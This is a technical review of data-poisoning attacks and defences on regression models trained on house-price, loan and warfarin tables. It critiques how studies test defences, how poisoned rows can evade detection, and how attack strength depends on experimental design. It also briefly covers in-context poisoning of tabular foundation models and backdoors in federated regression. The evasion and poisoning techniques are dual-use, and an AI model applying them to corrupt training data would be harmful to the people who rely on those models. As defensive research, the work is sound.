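### Why a defended model can beat the clean one

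For LASSO on the house data, TRIM's MSE was 6.42 percent lower than the clean model's. This is odd because the clean model was trained without poisoned rows.

TRIM keeps exactly $n$ rows. If it had removed exactly the poisoned rows, it would have trained on the same data as the clean model and, with the same penalty, had the same error. A lower error than the clean model's therefore means that, unless the penalty differed, TRIM kept some poisoned rows in place of an equal number of genuine ones and that this substitution helped.

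The Ames table has genuine rows whose removal might improve a model, such as the three very large houses in De Cock's data with unrepresentative prices. Kaggle's training file has about half of De Cock's sales, and each run trains on a third of that file. If both splits were random, a training set would have about a 42 percent chance of including at least one of the three houses. Foreclosures and other unusual sales would add more such rows.

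But Jagielski and colleagues report this gain only for LASSO. Ridge was trained on the same kind of data, so removing harmful outliers should presumably have helped it too. The gain is also small, reducing the typical error by 3.3 percent, or about $1,100 if the clean model is off by $35,000. The paper gives no spread for its five runs, and LASSO can select different features when a few rows change, so chance is a serious alternative explanation for the gain.

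A researcher could settle this by listing the genuine houses that TRIM discards. Using TRIM to remove the same number of rows from the unpoisoned table would also show whether the gain occurs without an attack.

### Proda and a flattering error score

*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* reports much larger improvements on clean models. It tests a new attack, Nopt, and a new defence, Proda, on the three datasets and a fourth of hourly bicycle rentals. Unlike the 2018 attack, Nopt maximizes the error over the whole training set, including the poisoned rows it has already added.

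Proda works like RANSAC with a fixed number of attempts. It draws $\beta$ random groups of $\gamma$ rows, fits a line to each group, finds the $n$ rows closest to each line, refits to those rows and keeps the fit with the lowest MSE. If the poisoning rate is $\rho$, a group has a probability of about $(1-\rho)^\gamma$ of containing no poison. Proda therefore needs

$$\beta = \frac{\ln \varepsilon}{\ln\!\big(1-(1-\rho)^{\gamma}\big)}$$

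groups to bring the chance of never drawing a clean one down to $\varepsilon$, which the study sets at 0.00001.

These are the study's MSEs for LASSO at a stated poisoning rate of 20 percent, with 300 clean training rows and groups of 70:

| Dataset | Clean model | Nopt, no defence | Nopt, then Proda |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Loan | 0.038 | 0.094 | 0.028 |
| Warfarin | 0.036 | 0.14 | 0.003 |
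| Bicycle rentals | 0.015 | 0.15 | About $2 \times 10^{-19}$ |

TRIM gave similar results. With small groups it usually did better than Proda, and the two converged as the groups grew.

The study attributes the improvement over the clean model to the removal of poor rows from the clean data. A simpler explanation is that the study seems to measure the error after a defence on the rows that the defence kept. TRIM and Proda both search for the set of rows with the lowest MSE, so a low MSE on that set shows that the search succeeded but is not evidence that the model would predict the price of another house better.

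The bicycle result supports this suspicion. No model predicts real rentals with practically zero error, so the kept rows must lie exactly on a plane, perhaps because one of the features nearly determines the number of rentals. The clean house result is also strange. The study's clean model has an MSE of 0.03, but predicting the average price for every house gives about 0.012 on Kaggle's file, and a fitted model should not do worse than that on its own training rows.

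Two of the study's tables also conflict. One gives the undefended errors for ordinary least squares, ridge and LASSO at 20 percent poison, and the other gives them for LASSO alone at 4, 12 and 20 percent. Yet both tables contain the same three numbers for each attack on each of the four datasets, such as 0.055, 0.07 and 0.085 for the 2018 attack on houses. At least one of the tables must be mislabelled, so the errors at 4 and 12 percent are best ignored.

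The defence experiments used only the first five columns of the house data, four of the loan data and three of the warfarin data. The study cites limited computing power as the reason, and the formula for $\beta$ shows why more columns require more computation. Proda needs at least one more row per group than there are columns. With five columns and a poisoning rate of 20 percent, 38 groups are enough if each has six rows, but about 807,000 are needed if each has 50. With all 275 house columns, Proda would need about $6 \times 10^{27}$ groups at the same poisoning rate.

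According to the study, TRIM can take exponential time in the worst case, while Proda's time has a fixed limit. That limit is fixed only for a given group size, and it grows exponentially as the groups get larger. The study's estimates are 0.021 seconds on average for TRIM and 807 seconds for Proda with groups of 50. TRIM's worst case remained theoretical in these experiments, but Proda's long running time is unavoidable on a wide table.

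### When the defender has to guess the amount of poison

TRIM needs the number of poisoned rows, and the two studies that tested wrong guesses disagree about which mistakes matter.

*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* recommends assuming 20 percent poison whenever the true figure is unknown, because underestimating it increased Proda's error while overestimating it seemed harmless. On the house price data, assuming 10 percent when the true figure was 20 percent gave an error of 0.075 instead of 0.005.

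*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* tests TRIM on the house, loan and warfarin datasets, each poisoned at a rate of 4 percent, using estimates of the poisoning rate from 0 to 10 percent. The average test error was lowest when the estimate was 4 percent and rose on either side, because a low estimate leaves poison in the data and a high one removes useful genuine rows.

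The second result is more believable because it comes from separate test rows. If a study measures the error on the rows that a defence keeps, discarding more rows will tend to lower the error, even if those rows contained useful information.

The same study proposes iTrim, which estimates the amount of poison by running TRIM with increasing guesses and comparing the training losses. Each higher guess reduces the loss sharply while poisoned rows with large errors remain, but only slightly once they are gone. iTrim selects the first guess whose loss differs from the previous one by less than 0.001.

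The tests covered 26 datasets, including the three from 2018. In each, the team used 25 percent of the rows as the attacker's substitute data, 60 percent for training and 15 percent for testing. It trained four linear and three nonlinear models with 0 to 10 percent poison. The attack was Flip, which moves the responses of copied rows to the opposite end of the range.

To imitate a cautious defender, the team gave TRIM a fixed guess of 14 percent for the amount of poison and let iTrim try guesses up to 14 percent. Both defences reduced the damage, but iTrim did better on average, especially when there was much less poison than TRIM assumed. Their results became more similar as the true amount approached 14 percent. The comparison shows that a good estimate helps, but not that iTrim would beat TRIM if TRIM had the right number.

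For warfarin, the study reports the average error in milligrams a week with 2 percent poison, before and after iTrim:

| Model | Clean | Poisoned | Poisoned, then iTrim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 |
| Ridge | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 |
| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 8.49 |
| Kernel ridge (nonlinear) | 8.41 | 10.98 | 8.41 |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 11.19 |

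With iTrim, the median model produced an acceptable dose for as many patients as it did without an attack. Support vector regression recovered least, with 2.9 percent fewer acceptable doses than its clean version.

Huber regression hardly needed a defence, since its error on the poisoned data was lower than ridge regression's after cleaning. This is the opposite of its 2018 result, and the attacks probably account for much of the difference. Flip's rows have the features of real patients and differ only in their doses, and Huber regression handles wrong responses well when the features are ordinary.

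StatP, the 2018 attack that needs no search, barely affected nonlinear models. With 10 percent poison, a neural network's error rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. A nonlinear model can fit the rows StatP adds, which lie in the corners of the feature range, without changing its predictions elsewhere. A defence that stops StatP on a linear model may therefore provide no benefit on a neural network.

With the study's settings, iTrim's guesses at the poisoning rate are 0, 2.8, 5.6, 8.4, 11.2 and 14 percent. As printed, its rule for choosing among them compares each guess with the one before it, so it can never choose 0. iTrim therefore discards at least 2.7 percent of the rows even if there has been no attack. In the warfarin training set, that is about 90 of the 3,300 patients.

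With a threshold of 0.001, iTrim can also miss smaller errors. If each step removes about 2.7 percent of the rows, the loss falls by 0.001 only when those rows have errors of around 0.2 or more, which is roughly $140,000 on the house data. If the poisoned prices are closer than this to the model's predictions, iTrim may stop before removing them.

The datasets themselves also vary between the studies, although they share the same names and origin:

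| Dataset | Jagielski and colleagues | *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* | *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 1,460 rows, 275 columns | 1,460 rows, 275 columns | 1,460 rows, 248 columns |
| Loan | 887,383 rows, 89 columns | 887,383 rows, 89 columns | 5,000 rows, 202 columns |
| Warfarin | 5,700 rows, 167 columns | 4,683 rows, 204 columns | 5,528 rows, 177 columns |

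The loan data has more than twice as many columns in one study as in the others, so it would be unwise to compare one defence's MSE from the first study with another's from the third.

### Poisoned rows that resemble genuine ones

The attacks in these tests are designed to cause the largest possible error, with little attempt to avoid detection. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that a real attacker would want to avoid detection, because a defender who notices poisoned data may discard the whole training set.

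Their 2026 study tests this on four datasets: the loan table, with the 2018 preprocessing, and data on heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances. They took the heart disease data, and their preparation of the appliance data, from work by Weerasinghe and colleagues. They also describe that group's defence for nonlinear regression, BIG-LID, but do not test it.

The attacker does not know the defence and uses a single weight to balance damage against closeness to genuine rows. At a weight of 1, the attacker considers only damage. At 0.3, the attacker accepts less damage in order to hide, and at 0.1, the attacker prioritises hiding. The models are ridge regression and neural networks, and each result is an average over ten random splits.

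The study scores a defence by how much it reduces the error of the undefended model:

$$\text{gain} = 100 \times \frac{\text{error without the defence}-\text{error with it}}{\text{error without the defence}}$$

A negative gain means that the defence made predictions worse. The first set of experiments tested TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, a method that looks for rows with an unusual influence on training. Most of them had a negative gain when the attacker prioritised hiding. Huber regression did badly on every dataset except the appliances dataset. Even against the attack that makes no attempt to hide, some defences helped only when less than about 15 percent of the data was poisoned. The results for neural networks were generally worse.

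TRIM does harm in these cases because it always discards as many rows as are expected to be poisoned. If the poisoned rows have smaller errors than some genuine ones, it discards those genuine rows and keeps the poisoned ones. Poisoned rows are hard to detect in the loan data because the genuine interest rates are so scattered. If the clean model's MSE is about 0.02, its typical error is about 0.14 on the rescaled range, compared with about 0.05 for houses.

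A defence can still be worth using even if its gain against some attacks is negative. An inconspicuous attack does less damage, so the defence has less to repair. Suppose such an attack raises the error from 0.10 to 0.11 and a defence raises it further to 0.12. The gain is −9 percent. If the same defence reduces the error from 0.50 to 0.12 against an aggressive attack, the gain is 76 percent. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect might well accept the small loss in the first case to get the protection in the second.

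The failures against aggressive attacks are more worrying because the defence does worst when the damage is greatest. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues believe that the defence fails once the poisoned rows have moved the model so far that genuine rows have larger errors than poisoned ones. In a synthetic example, TRIM began to miss poisoned rows at about 24 percent poison, even though it was given their exact number.

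The six-point example shows the same thing if the attacker adds a second poisoned row at (1, 0), so that 29 percent of the data is poisoned. The line fitted to all seven points has an error of 0.55 at the genuine point (1, 1) but only 0.45 at the poisoned points. A defence that starts from this line and removes the rows with the largest errors will remove a genuine point first.

### BayesClean

The same study proposes BayesClean, which does not require an estimate of the amount of poison. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a mean and a standard deviation, and rejects rows whose responses are more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean. That number is the same for every dataset and amount of poison. The standard deviation reflects both the noise in the data and the uncertainty about the weights. Poison that is inconsistent with the genuine data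 increases the standard deviation, so the range of accepted responses widens as the attack grows.

BayesClean's rejection rule seems to be misprinted and is worth checking before implementation. As printed, it compares the size of the response with the size of the upper limit. With responses between 0 and 1, this would accept any row whose response is far too low, including the poisoned point at (1, 0). The text describes an interval around the prediction, so the rule should presumably compare the distance between the response and the prediction with the width of that interval.

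A second set of experiments compared BayesClean with TRIM, SEVER, Proda and DUTI, which uses a small set of trusted clean rows to find harmful ones. In most cases, TRIM, SEVER and Proda did well with little poison and worse with a lot. BayesClean was competitive when there was little poison and the attack was aggressive. Above roughly 20 to 30 percent poison, it did better than most of the others, even when the attacker tried to avoid detection. DUTI also did well, except on the Boston data, but it had an advantage because the other methods received no trusted rows.

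The widening band can let poisoned points through when the dataset is small. In the original six-point example, with one poisoned point, the predictive standard deviation at $x$ = 1 is about 0.46 if the prior on the weights is weak. The poisoned point misses the line by 0.625, or about 1.3 standard deviations, so a cut-off of two would keep it. TRIM removes that point in five of its six possible starts. Six rows is an extreme case, but it shows that BayesClean gives up some sensitivity in exchange for not needing to know the number of poisoned rows.

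### Which rankings hold

Each new defence did well in the study that introduced it, against an attack that its designers chose:

| Study | Datasets | Attack in the defence tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | House, loan, warfarin | OptP | TRIM far ahead of Huber, RANSAC and RONI |
| *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* | The same three and bicycle rentals, with few columns | Mainly Nopt | Proda about equal to TRIM with large groups |
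| *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* | The same three and 23 others | Flip | iTrim ahead of TRIM with a fixed guess |
| Carnerero-Cano and colleagues | Loan and three others | Aggressive and inconspicuous rows | BayesClean ahead of TRIM with a lot of poison |

The best-supported result is that trimming works when the poisoned rows have large errors and make up a modest share of the data, and the defender has a good estimate of their number. Under those conditions, TRIM or iTrim succeeded on all three datasets against both OptP and Flip. The 2026 results on the loan data are broadly consistent with this, as TRIM did well at low poisoning rates and worse at high ones.

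TRIM also outperformed RANSAC and RONI on all three datasets, but only against OptP. RANSAC did poorly because it was unlikely to draw a clean sample, so it would probably do poorly on any dataset with this many columns. RONI has been tested less.

Huber regression does not rank consistently among the defences. It was much worse than no defence in 2018, almost unaffected by Flip on the warfarin data, and poor on three of the four datasets in 2026. It is still worth including when an attack changes only the responses, even though it failed against OptP.

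Proda has shown no advantage over TRIM on full-sized versions of these datasets, and it could not run on the house data without dropping most of the columns. Running TRIM from several random starts gives much of the same protection against a bad starting sample with far less computation.

Only one study has shown BayesClean outperforming other defences at high poisoning rates, and of the three datasets, it tested only Lending Club. BayesClean's uncertainty estimates could behave quite differently on the house data, which has far fewer rows per column. Poisoning more than 20 percent of the warfarin data would require several research groups to collude, so BayesClean's main advantage there would be that it doesn't need a guess about the number of poisoned rows.

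## What experiments on these datasets leave untested

In most of these experiments, the attacker could supply up to a fifth of the training rows and choose nearly every value in them. The researchers worked with fixed tables, mostly attacked linear models, and measured damage to predictions overall. Each of these choices makes the results harder to apply to a real assessor, lender or clinic.

### Who could add the rows

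Jagielski and colleagues argue that poisoning is becoming easier because many models need regular retraining on new data, some of which comes from outsiders. Security software, for example, learns from threat reports on public websites, where attackers can post reports of their own. Medical models may learn from measurements sent by patients' devices. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues add the example of compromised sensors, described earlier.

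The house, loan and warfarin tables did not come from sources like these. The Ames house sales come from the assessor's records. The original spreadsheet has 3,970 real sales, so an attacker would have to add about 990 false ones, more than a year's worth, to make up a fifth of the total. A buyer and seller could agree to report a false price, but that changes only one row. An employee or a hacker could enter false sales in bulk, but someone with that much access might be able to change the valuation they care about directly. They would have reason to poison the data mainly if a direct change were easier to trace.

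Supplying a fifth of a large lender's records would be harder still, because it would take about 222,000 false loans on top of the 887,383 real ones. Even at $1,000 each, the false loans would total $222 million, and the borrower still could not choose the interest rate. The experiments avoid this difficulty by using a small sample of about 467 clean training loans, so 117 poisoned rows are enough for a poisoning rate of 20 percent. Added to the full table, the same 117 rows would make up 0.013 percent.

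The warfarin dataset is the easiest of the three for an insider to poison, because each research group enters its own patients' records. But the average group supplied only 4.8 percent of the patients, and the 2018 paper reports detailed scores only for the house and loan datasets, at poisoning rates of 12 percent and above.

The assumed amount of poison matters a great deal for warfarin. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues attacked the released files with 4 to 20 poisoned rows for every 100 clean ones. From the lowest amount to the highest, the MSE on the warfarin data rose from 0.0038 to 0.0251, making the typical dose error about 2.6 times as large. On the house data, the MSE rose from 0.0112 to 0.0274, making the typical price error only about 1.6 times as large.

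These are some ways an attacker could get rows into the tables:

| Attacker | What he controls | Plausible amount |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer and seller who misreport a price | The price and perhaps a few details of the house | A few sales |
| Borrower | Loan amount, purpose and unverified income, but not the rate | As many loans as he can obtain |
| Research group | Every field of its own patients' records | About 270 patients on average |
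| Person who maintains a public copy | Every field of every row | Any share |

Only someone who controls a public copy of a dataset could easily reach a poisoning rate of 20 percent. They could also edit or delete genuine rows, which the 2018 attacks do not involve. This would affect the students, researchers and start-ups that download the file, who could detect the changes if the original publisher had provided a checksum.

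The usual argument for high poisoning rates is that a security test should assume a strong attacker. This is reasonable for comparing defences, because a weak attack may not reveal any difference between them. But testing at high rates does not show how likely the damage is, and a defence that ranks first at 20 percent may not rank first at 2 percent.

A better experiment would specify how the attacker gets access to the data, estimate the effort or money each poisoned row would take, and report the damage for every number of poisoned rows, starting from one. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum et al., 2021) includes a case study of how many poisoned images an attacker could place in a dataset built from internet searches. An equivalent study for warfarin would simulate an attacker who controls one research group at a time and alters its existing records. Altering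 records also removes genuine information, so the results could differ from those of an attack that only adds rows.

### Rows that could not exist

The 2018 attacks keep each encoded column between 0 and 1. This rules out a negative floor area, but it allows a house that is half in one neighbourhood and half in another, or a patient with two genotypes at the same position in a gene.

It is unclear whether the team corrected such rows before training on them. According to Guedes-Ayala and colleagues, earlier attacks treated categories as numbers and then rounded them to fit the encoding, but the search algorithm printed in the 2018 paper has no rounding step. StatP does round its features but can still give a variable two categories or none.

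One can check whether the poisoned rows are legal by running the attack with the scripts in Jagielski's *manip-ml*, saving the rows it produces and looking at the columns for each categorical variable. In a legal row, one of those columns is 1 and the rest are 0.

Whether an illegal row does more harm than a legal one depends partly on the encoding. Suppose a table has one feature, a category with five possible values. There are 20 rows in each category, and every response is 0.2. The attacker adds one row with a response of 1. Ordinary least squares gives these results:

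| Poisoned row | Columns in the model | Increase in MSE on genuine rows |
|---|---|---|
| One category | Either encoding | 0.0003 |
| A 1 in every category column | Constant and four categories | 0.0015 |
| A 1 in every category column | Constant and all five categories | 0 |

With four category columns, the illegal row does about five times as much damage as the legal one. With all five columns, the illegal row does no damage, because the model can set the constant to 0 and every category's weight to 0.2. It then predicts 0.2 for each genuine row and exactly 1 for the illegal row.

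This escape is limited because the model has only one such spare adjustment for each categorical variable. It cannot absorb dozens of different illegal rows, and ridge and LASSO penalize the weights it would need. But the example shows that the choice between four and five columns, which papers rarely report, can change the result completely.

*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* acknowledges that its poisoned rows may be physically impossible. It argues that extra freedom can only help the attacker, so a model that survives the worst attack with impossible rows will also survive the worst realistic one.

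That argument holds for the true worst case, but searches seldom find it. In the same study, none of 128 attempts to prove an attack optimal succeeded within an hour. On breast cancer data with 5 percent poison, the best attack found gave a loss of 45.6, while the lowest proven upper limit was 73.8. No realistic attack can exceed 73.8, but a different search restricted to realistic rows might find one that exceeds 45.6.

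An upper limit on the damage can also be far too pessimistic. A defender can reject every row with two neighbourhoods without knowing anything about the attack. If every poisoned row has two neighbourhoods, this check removes them all and the damage falls to zero.

Guedes-Ayala and colleagues avoid illegal categories by building the rule into the attack. For a variable with $k$ possible categories, the columns $b_1, \dots, b_k$ of a poisoned row have to satisfy

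$$b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_k = 1, \qquad b_i \in \{0,1\}$$

Their method first optimizes the numerical features. Then it takes each poisoned row in turn and builds two versions of it, one with the highest-weighted category of every categorical variable and one with the lowest. It selects the version whose prediction is further from the row's response and keeps it if the attack improves. After refitting the model and going through all the rows, it optimizes the numerical features again.

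On every dataset tested, this attack produced a higher MSE than an older method that leaves the categories in the copied rows unchanged. Using only legal categories therefore does not make an attack weak. The comparison does not measure how much an attacker would gain from illegal categories, although Guedes-Ayala and colleagues report that Şuvak's team tried optimizing categories as numbers and rounding them afterwards, and found no improvement.

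A row with legal categories can still be impossible. Because the method picks the category for each variable separately, it could give a house no basement in one column and an excellent basement in another. Ruling this out requires rules that connect the columns:

| Table | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| House | A house without a garage has room for no cars |
| House | The year of sale is not earlier than the year of construction |
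| Loan | The monthly payment matches the amount, term and interest rate |
| Loan | A borrower's open credit accounts do not outnumber all his accounts |
| Warfarin | A patient has one genotype at each tested position |

The payment rule is especially strict. In the earlier example of a $10,000 loan over 36 months, an attacker who changes the rate from 12 to 26.06 percent also has to change the payment from $332.14 to about $403.22. If the payment is one of the model's features, this change makes the row look more like a genuine high-rate loan, so it probably distorts the model less.

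The TabularBench benchmark uses written rules of this kind for LCLD, its version of the loan data. It tests attacks in which someone edits an application to change the decision of a model that is already trained, so its results are not about poisoning.

How an experimenter uses the rules can make a model look more or less robust than it is. If an attack ignores the rules and the experimenter throws out its illegal rows afterwards, the model may seem safe only because the attack spent its attempts on those rows. A search that follows the rules from the start is a fairer test. The same applies to poisoning experiments, so it would be useful to report three scores: one with values free to vary between 0 and 1, one with only legal categories allowed, and one with all the rules enforced.

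A simpler option is to copy genuine records and change only the response, as the Flip attack does. The features are consistent with each other because they come from real records, but the new response may still be implausible.

### Random splits and the order of events

Jagielski and colleagues argue that poisoning is a threat partly because some models learn continually from new data, but they test it on fixed tables. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also use random splits, following the usual assumption that all training rows are independent draws from one distribution. If that assumption holds, the date of a row does not matter and a random split is the right choice.

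Testing on a random split assumes that future data will resemble the training data, which is a poor assumption for loans and house sales. But random splits separate the effect of poison from the effect of changing prices. They are also easy to repeat, so researchers can measure how much a score varies by chance, whereas a split by date usually gives only one result.

A random split also hides the speed of an attack. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 genuine loans a month and retrains each month on the last twelve months of data. An attacker starts adding 500 false loans a month. The poisoning rate is 0.4 percent after one month, 2.4 percent after six and 4.8 percent after twelve. If the attacker then stops, the poison disappears over the following year. An experiment at a fixed rate of 4.8 percent tests only the peak and cannot show whether the lender would notice the attack before then.

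A random test split can also understate the harm a defence does when conditions change. Suppose a clean table has 80 older loans at 10 percent interest and 20 recent ones at 12 percent, and the model predicts the average, 10.4 percent. A lender who expects 20 percent poison uses TRIM to discard the 20 rows with the largest errors. Those are the recent loans, so the prediction falls to 10 percent. If the next loans are also at 12 percent, the squared error rises from 2.56 to 4, or by 56 percent. On a random test sample with the original mix of old and recent loans, it rises by 25 percent.

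Random splits may help the attacker too. The highest LASSO score on the house data came from an attack whose damage was measured on validation rows while the poison was being designed. In a random split, those rows cover the same years as the test rows. A real attacker would have only past sales to work with, and poison designed on them might not work on later sales. Nobody has measured how much of the high score would remain in that case.

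*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* includes a table where the order of the rows matters. The task is to use the S&P 500 share index's movements on the previous five days and the trading volume to predict whether the index will rise or fall. The random split places some later days in the training set and earlier ones in the test set. It can also put the answer for a test day in the training data, because each day's movement is a feature in the next day's row. A logistic regression is unlikely to exploit this, but a more flexible model might.

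The clean model was right 51.2 percent of the time, although always predicting a rise would be right about 52 percent of the time. Poisoning reduced the model's accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points, which is less than the variation between runs. The researchers rightly say that the low accuracy is no evidence that the model is easy to poison. The small drop doesn't show that it is hard to poison either, because the clean model's accuracy was already close to chance.

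The best remedy is to use several cut-off dates. An experimenter could train on one year of loans and test on the next three months, then move both periods forward by three months and repeat. This gives several results, each from a model trained only on loans issued before its test loans. Also training a clean model at every cut-off separates the damage caused by poisoning from the damage caused by drift, and repeating the experiment with a random split of the same rows shows how much the choice of split affects the results.

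### Small tables, linear models and general damage

Small changes to an experiment can greatly affect how well an attack works. Schwarzschild and colleagues showed this for image classifiers by recreating four attacks and changing one part of the set-up at a time. All four attacks try to make a model misclassify a chosen image or group of images.

The feature collision attack succeeded in 92 percent of trials in its original setting. Its success rate fell to 51 percent with a more common training method and images varied by flipping and cropping. The success rate of a related attack, convex polytope, fell from 88 to 19 percent. A third attack's success rate fell from 69 to 18 percent against a more widely used network.

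In one benchmark, hiding the victim's model also weakened the strongest attack, which succeeded 85 percent of the time when the attacker had the victim's network and 8.5 percent when the victim used a different one. In the 2018 regression experiments, poison designed on substitute data usually worked about as well as poison designed on the real data. But the attacker still knew which kind of model the victim used, so those results do not show that poison carries over from one kind of model to another.

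Schwarzschild and colleagues also kept the poison at 1 percent of the dataset while changing the dataset's size. The attacks showed no consistent trend, and which of two attacks did better depended on the size. They conclude that using the same percentage of poison does not make results comparable across datasets of different sizes.

For linear regression, the percentage of poisoned rows is in one respect a better measure than their number, because duplicating every row, including the poisoned ones, leaves the ordinary least squares line unchanged. But real tables grow through new data, and new house sales add examples of rare categories, which makes each weight harder to move. The attacker also needs more poisoned rows to reach the same percentage of a larger table. Experimenters should therefore vary the table's size twice, once with a fixed percentage of poisoned rows and once with a fixed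 number.

Recent research covers more datasets, but many are still small. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) uses eight tables of 214 to 4,601 rows. All the tasks have two classes, and the researchers keep only numeric features, which avoids the problem of illegal categories but leaves it untested. With 5 percent poison, accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on breast cancer data, 13.2 on counterfeit banknotes and 26 on spam, so testing only one of these tables could have given a misleading picture of how dangerous the attack is.

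The choice of measure matters for classifiers too. On a table of American colleges, 20 percent poison lowered accuracy by 18.5 percentage points, while a correlation score that is zero for uninformative predictions fell almost to zero. Accuracy can understate the damage here because 73 percent of the rows belong to one class, so a useless model can still be right most of the time.

Nonlinear regression models have been tested less, and a weak attack can make them look safe. StatP barely affected a neural network in the iTrim study, but it comes from an analysis of linear regression. *Inverting gradient attacks makes powerful data poisoning* (2025) describes an attack built for neural networks that reduced them to random-level performance with as little as 1 percent poison. Nobody has tried this attack in place of StatP on the house, loan or warfarin data, so the iTrim result does not show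 that neural networks are safe from poisoning.

Tabular foundation models are a newer kind of model that needs no training on the victim's table. They are trained in advance, mostly on artificial tables. To make a prediction, the model takes the row to predict and a set of labelled rows, called the context, as input. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) tests what happens when an attacker puts a false row in the context.

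The attacker copies the row whose prediction he wants to change, gives the copy the wrong label and overwrites a random row of the context with it. On average over 30 datasets, a single copy reversed 53 percent of correct predictions in the TabICL model and 65 percent in the TabPFN model. Three copies reversed almost all correct predictions in both models. Copies with the correct label had almost no effect, which shows that the false label caused the change.

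The context had up to 2,400 rows, so one copy could be as little as 0.04 percent of it. Performance on other rows hardly changed, so an experimenter who checked only overall error would probably miss the attack.

Alparslan gave the same poisoned rows to three ordinary models. These copied rows almost always changed a random forest's prediction. They changed the predictions of CatBoost, which also uses decision trees, about as often as those of the foundation models, but they hardly affected logistic regression. A study that tested only linear models could therefore conclude that this attack is harmless.

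The percentages warrant some caution because Alparslan selected datasets with two classes and only numeric features, on which both foundation models already worked well. The attacker also needs permission to write to the source of the context, and a simple search for duplicates would find the attacker's rows. The attack is deliberately conspicuous because its purpose is to show that the context needs protection. But an attacker can delete the row after the prediction, so a later check of the table may miss it.

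Linear regression can also be vulnerable to this kind of attack when the table is small and wide. If an attacker adds one copy of a row with a false response, ordinary least squares moves the prediction for that row by a fraction

$$\frac{h}{1+h}$$

of the distance between the clean prediction and the false response. Here $h$ is the row's leverage, as in the earlier formula for a single poisoned row. At the average leverage in the 2018 house experiments, 0.59, the fraction is 37 percent. If the clean model predicts $163,000 for a house and the false copy has a price of $755,000, one poisoned row raises the prediction by about $220,000. It adds only about 0.0003 to the MSE on the training houses.

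With 90 weights and the full loan table's 887,383 rows, the average leverage is about 0.0001, so one copy would move a prediction only about 0.01 percent of the distance. The small samples in the 2018 experiments may therefore exaggerate how easily an attacker could change one borrower's interest rate, though they may be realistic for a model of a small town's house prices.

General error scores can also miss backdoor attacks, another type of targeted attack. Simonov (2024), in *Backdoor attacks in federated learning with regression*, tests them on linear regression, both on a single table and in federated learning, where each participant trains on its own data and shares only model updates. One of his examples is a group of hospitals in which one has been compromised. He found that the FoolsGold defence worked except when there was exactly one attacker. A single dishonest or compromised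 group is probably the most plausible case for a consortium like the one that collected the warfarin data.

### Choosing datasets for a new study

A researcher can use the house, loan and warfarin data in a new study, but each is suited to different questions. The house data is useful for studying rare categories and inconsistent fields, the loan data for time and table size, and the warfarin data for compromised contributors. The following procedure helps to decide which to include and what else to add:

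1. **Start with the attacker.** Write down how he gets rows into the table, which columns he controls, how many rows he can afford and whether he can alter existing ones. If nobody could plausibly do this to a candidate dataset, use it only to compare methods, or choose another.
2. **Check that the clean model is useful.** Compare it with predicting the average or the most common class. If it does no better, as with the share index, an attack on it will reveal little.
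3. **Look for dates and sources.** Choose at least one table that records when each row arrived or who supplied it, and keep that information when cleaning the data. Test on later rows or on sources left out of training.
4. **Write the consistency rules before the attack.** Run them on the genuine rows first. If many genuine rows fail, either the rule is wrong or the data needs correcting. Then compare attacks with and without the rules.
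5. **Vary the size.** Use at least one table large enough to test at several sizes. Report both the number of poisoned rows and their share, and include the number of rows per column.
6. **Add a different model and a different goal.** Alongside linear regression, test a model based on decision trees or a neural network, with an attack designed for it. Include a targeted attack and measure the chosen predictions separately from the overall error.
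7. **Keep one older table for comparison.** Use the 2018 team's processed file and repeat a published result before changing anything. If the clean model's error does not match, find out why before testing a new attack.

Most researchers will not have time to do all of this on every dataset. Testing on two or three datasets chosen for different reasons is more informative than testing on a dozen small ones with the same random split, linear model and attacker.
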